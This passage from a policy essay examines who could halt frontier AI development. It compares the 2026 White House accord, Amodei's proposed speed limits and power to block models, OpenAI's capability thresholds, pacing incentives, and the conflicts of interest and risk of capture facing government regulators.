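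The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control, under which each company will monitor its models "during training and deployment", have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

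| Rule | Covers models used only internally | Lets an authority order a halt |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly not | Yes, but only of supply in Europe |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No |
| Illinois audits | Depends on what the auditor examines | No |
| White House accord | Yes | No |

The one authority that can order a halt cannot reach the models that matter most for a destabilizing lead.

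### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering automated research as well as weapons and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. On 30 November, he proposed that the government also be able to block training and internal use if it found an unacceptable risk and followed a defined administrative process, according to HotAir's summary in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

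| Principle | What it would require | Who would control the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally | The developer, if it writes the assessment |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or organisations they license, with power to block | The government |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with access like an employee's | Whoever appoints them |
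| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Nobody at first, then the agency that can extend the wait |
| Pacing | No training or deployment above certain capability levels unless safety has kept up | Whoever sets the levels and runs the tests |

The power to block is the largest change, because a halt could begin without the developer declaring anything. But the tests would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. A model could pass every test and still give its developer a dangerous lead, unless officials treated the lead itself as a national security risk.

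The speed limit deals with the lead more directly. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that Amodei compares it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. In the earlier example, a new model arrives every six weeks and makes research 10% faster. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave researchers with a model about one and a half to two generations old, making them 13% to 18% slower than without the rule. The rule slows a developer more when AI is speeding up its research more. If each new model doubled the pace of research, the same wait would make researchers 63% to 77% slower.

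Only a much more capable model would have to wait, so somebody has to define "much". If the threshold were 5 points on Epoch's index, a developer could train a series of models that each scored 4 points higher than the last and never wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

The effect of a review requirement also depends on what happens if the agency does nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework in which CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release it if the agency missed a deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on the agency's staffing. Amodei's wait has a milder form of this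 problem. The developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days even if the agency was understaffed, but could then go ahead unless the agency was ready to justify an extension.

Congress has not passed anything like this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the president could still veto a bill. Some Democrats want stricter rules than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would leave the developer less room for judgement than a threshold it can argue has not been reached, but an official would still have to decide which models are superintelligent.

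### OpenAI's limits without an enforcer

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. It calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

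OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore get much further ahead through better reasoning while its perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code that outsiders cannot check.

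Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role and do not say who would verify compliance or punish a breach. They concede that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment". Unless someone else is given that task, each developer will decide how the standards apply to its own case.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It also suggested that the leading developers could agree on a maximum rate of progress per year, backed by such an organisation. Under these arrangements, OpenAI would not have been the one to decide when limits applied. The 2026 proposal is more specific about what to measure but leaves out who decides.

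### Pacing through incentives

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks "pace" is vague and proposes a definition. Analysts would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to move computing power and staff out of that research. It could use those resources to deploy existing AI more widely or to make further automation safer.

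Unlike most existing laws, the scheme considers the danger of a lead, since the institute lists the concentration of power in a leading company among the risks of automated research. The scheme's remedy may also cost a developer less than a pause would, since the developer earns money by selling more of its existing AI.

But an incentive leaves the choice with the developer. It works only if it is worth more than the research the developer gives up, so a company with a large and growing lead would need an enormous one. The institute also leaves open whether the US government should influence where the resources go. In the near term, it recommends preparations, such as giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, about as much as Anthropic took in every 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026. CAISI would also gain the power to advise senior officials and companies directly, though Anthropic could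 ignore the advice.

The institute chose this caution because it wants measures that are worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless, and because it wants to avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Both are good reasons to build expertise before granting powers. But if the danger arrived before those powers were granted, nobody outside the company could order a halt.

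### A government that also wants to win

The main objection to all these plans is that a government may have the same conflict of interest as the developer. The government's primary interest is public safety, but it also gains tax revenue, military strength and prestige when its companies are ahead of a rival state's.

Trump's statements in September show how strong this interest can be. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the day Trump signed the accord, he vowed not to "stifle" AI and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu adds that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Trump has also argued for lighter rules by citing the danger that China will catch up, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

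A president may sincerely believe that Americans are safer if the United States leads in AI, and he may be right. He is then in much the same position as a founder who believes people are safer if her company leads.

In the earlier example of when a developer should stop, suppose a government counts only the harm to its own citizens, which is a quarter of the $100 trillion that a catastrophe would cost, and a delay costs its economy $65 billion. It should want the developer to stop if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.26%. If the government also expects the delay to cost it a national lead that it values at $1 trillion, its threshold rises to about 4.3%, close to the company's 5%. A government with these priorities would rarely overrule the company.

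The result depends on whether the country would lose its lead by delaying. If only a tenth of the lead's value were at risk, the threshold would be about 0.7%. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so the smaller loss may be more realistic, but an official who wants to keep racing has a reason to assume the larger one.

The US government has a stake in America's lead over China and no comparable stake in which American company leads, so it might judge Anthropic's lead over OpenAI more fairly. But it favours some AI companies and is hostile to others. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and Anthropic clashed with the Department of War in February 2026. An administration could call a disliked company's lead dangerous and overlook an equal lead at a company it favoured.

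Export controls, which both Amodei and the Institute for Progress support, would widen the American lead to allow more time for safety work. But a government that had worked for years to extend its lead would probably find it as hard as a company would to give up some of that lead for safety.

### Who writes the rules

Even a government that wanted to be strict would have to get much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. The accord also leaves the standards to those companies, since its signatories will meet to agree on best practices.

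HotAir, a conservative site, argues that Amodei's plan would put his associates in charge of the whole industry, because Anthropic's founders and investors have close ties to the organisations that would supply the evaluators. This goes too far, because government agencies could run the tests themselves and METR takes no payment for its assessments. But Amodei would also let agencies license outside organisations to run them. With so few qualified evaluators, the first to get a licence would probably be those that developers already know and trust.

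One test for capture is whether a proposed rule would have restricted anything its proposers had already done. Amodei's waiting period could have delayed the use of the unreleased models behind Anthropic's own acceleration, depending on how the law defined a large enough jump. The draft bill that Anthropic promoted earlier in the autumn would probably not have affected those models, because it set such a high bar for stopping a model. A rule can fail this test and still be useful, but legislators should ask its proposers to explain why.

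### Giving the lead to the state

Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who attacked Amodei's essay, also thinks the whole plan would fail if the regulator did. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off.

Officials who can block a model could approve it on condition that the army or the police get to use it first. The company's lead would then pass to a government that already has soldiers, courts and prisons. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha describes the worry that AI might work very efficiently for institutions that already have coercive power. Amodei shares this worry and has proposed limits on domestic autonomous weapons and safeguards on how the state uses AI.

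The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains why such safeguards might be needed. Soldiers and civil servants have values of their own, and a president who wants to do something outrageous needs many of them to cooperate. Replacing these people with AI systems could remove this check. The institute proposes that Congress approve major government uses of AI, much as the Senate approves senior officials.

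A law could also separate the power to stop a model from the power to use it. The agency that tested models would have no right to operate them for other purposes, and the departments that wanted to use them would have no influence over the agency's verdicts. A determined president could still abuse both powers, but would need the cooperation of more people who could refuse.

### Several judges, courts and inspectors

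Governments could also divide the decision among judges with different stakes. Suppose three authorities each have a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous lead and a 10% chance of seeing one that isn't there. If any one of them can order a halt, they miss the danger only 6% of the time, but they wrongly stop a harmless developer 27% of the time. If two must agree, they wrongly stop a harmless developer only 3% of the time, but they miss the danger 35% of the time. A sensible compromise would let any one authority order a two-week halt and require a second to agree before extending it.

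These figures assume that the authorities make their mistakes independently. Three federal agencies that all want to beat China would tend to miss the same danger. The European Commission has much less to gain from an American lead, though it might be too quick to call one dangerous. It also cannot stop training in California. American states have different interests from the federal government and have jurisdiction over companies on their territory. This is a good reason to let them pass stricter laws, as Amodei now proposes.

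Judges do not have to win elections on the economy or the race with China, but they need a legal standard and usually act slowly. Plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them from developing AI, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Such plaintiffs normally have to show that they face a concrete injury, which is difficult when they complain that a company may become too powerful. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the new rules, but people would receive compensation only after the harm had occurred.

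Courts can also review what a regulator does. In the United States, a developer can usually challenge an order to stop, but courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to act, a rule the Supreme Court set in *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985. An agency that feared lawsuits would therefore have a reason to do nothing. Congress could correct this by giving states or members of the public the right to challenge a refusal to act.

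International verification would reduce the government's conflict of interest. If the United States could confirm that China had also stopped, it would no longer lose the national lead by delaying, and the threshold in the example would fall from 4.3% back to 0.26%. The Institute for Progress recommends building a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify, developing ways to monitor foreign computing without the other side's cooperation, and using the existing talks with China to prepare for inspections.

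The IAEA, which OpenAI proposed as a model in 2023, is also an example of how inspections can miss the leaders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections, but the five states it recognises as nuclear powers admit inspectors only on terms they have offered voluntarily. If an AI agreement copied this arrangement, the countries with the most advanced developers would decide what inspectors could see.
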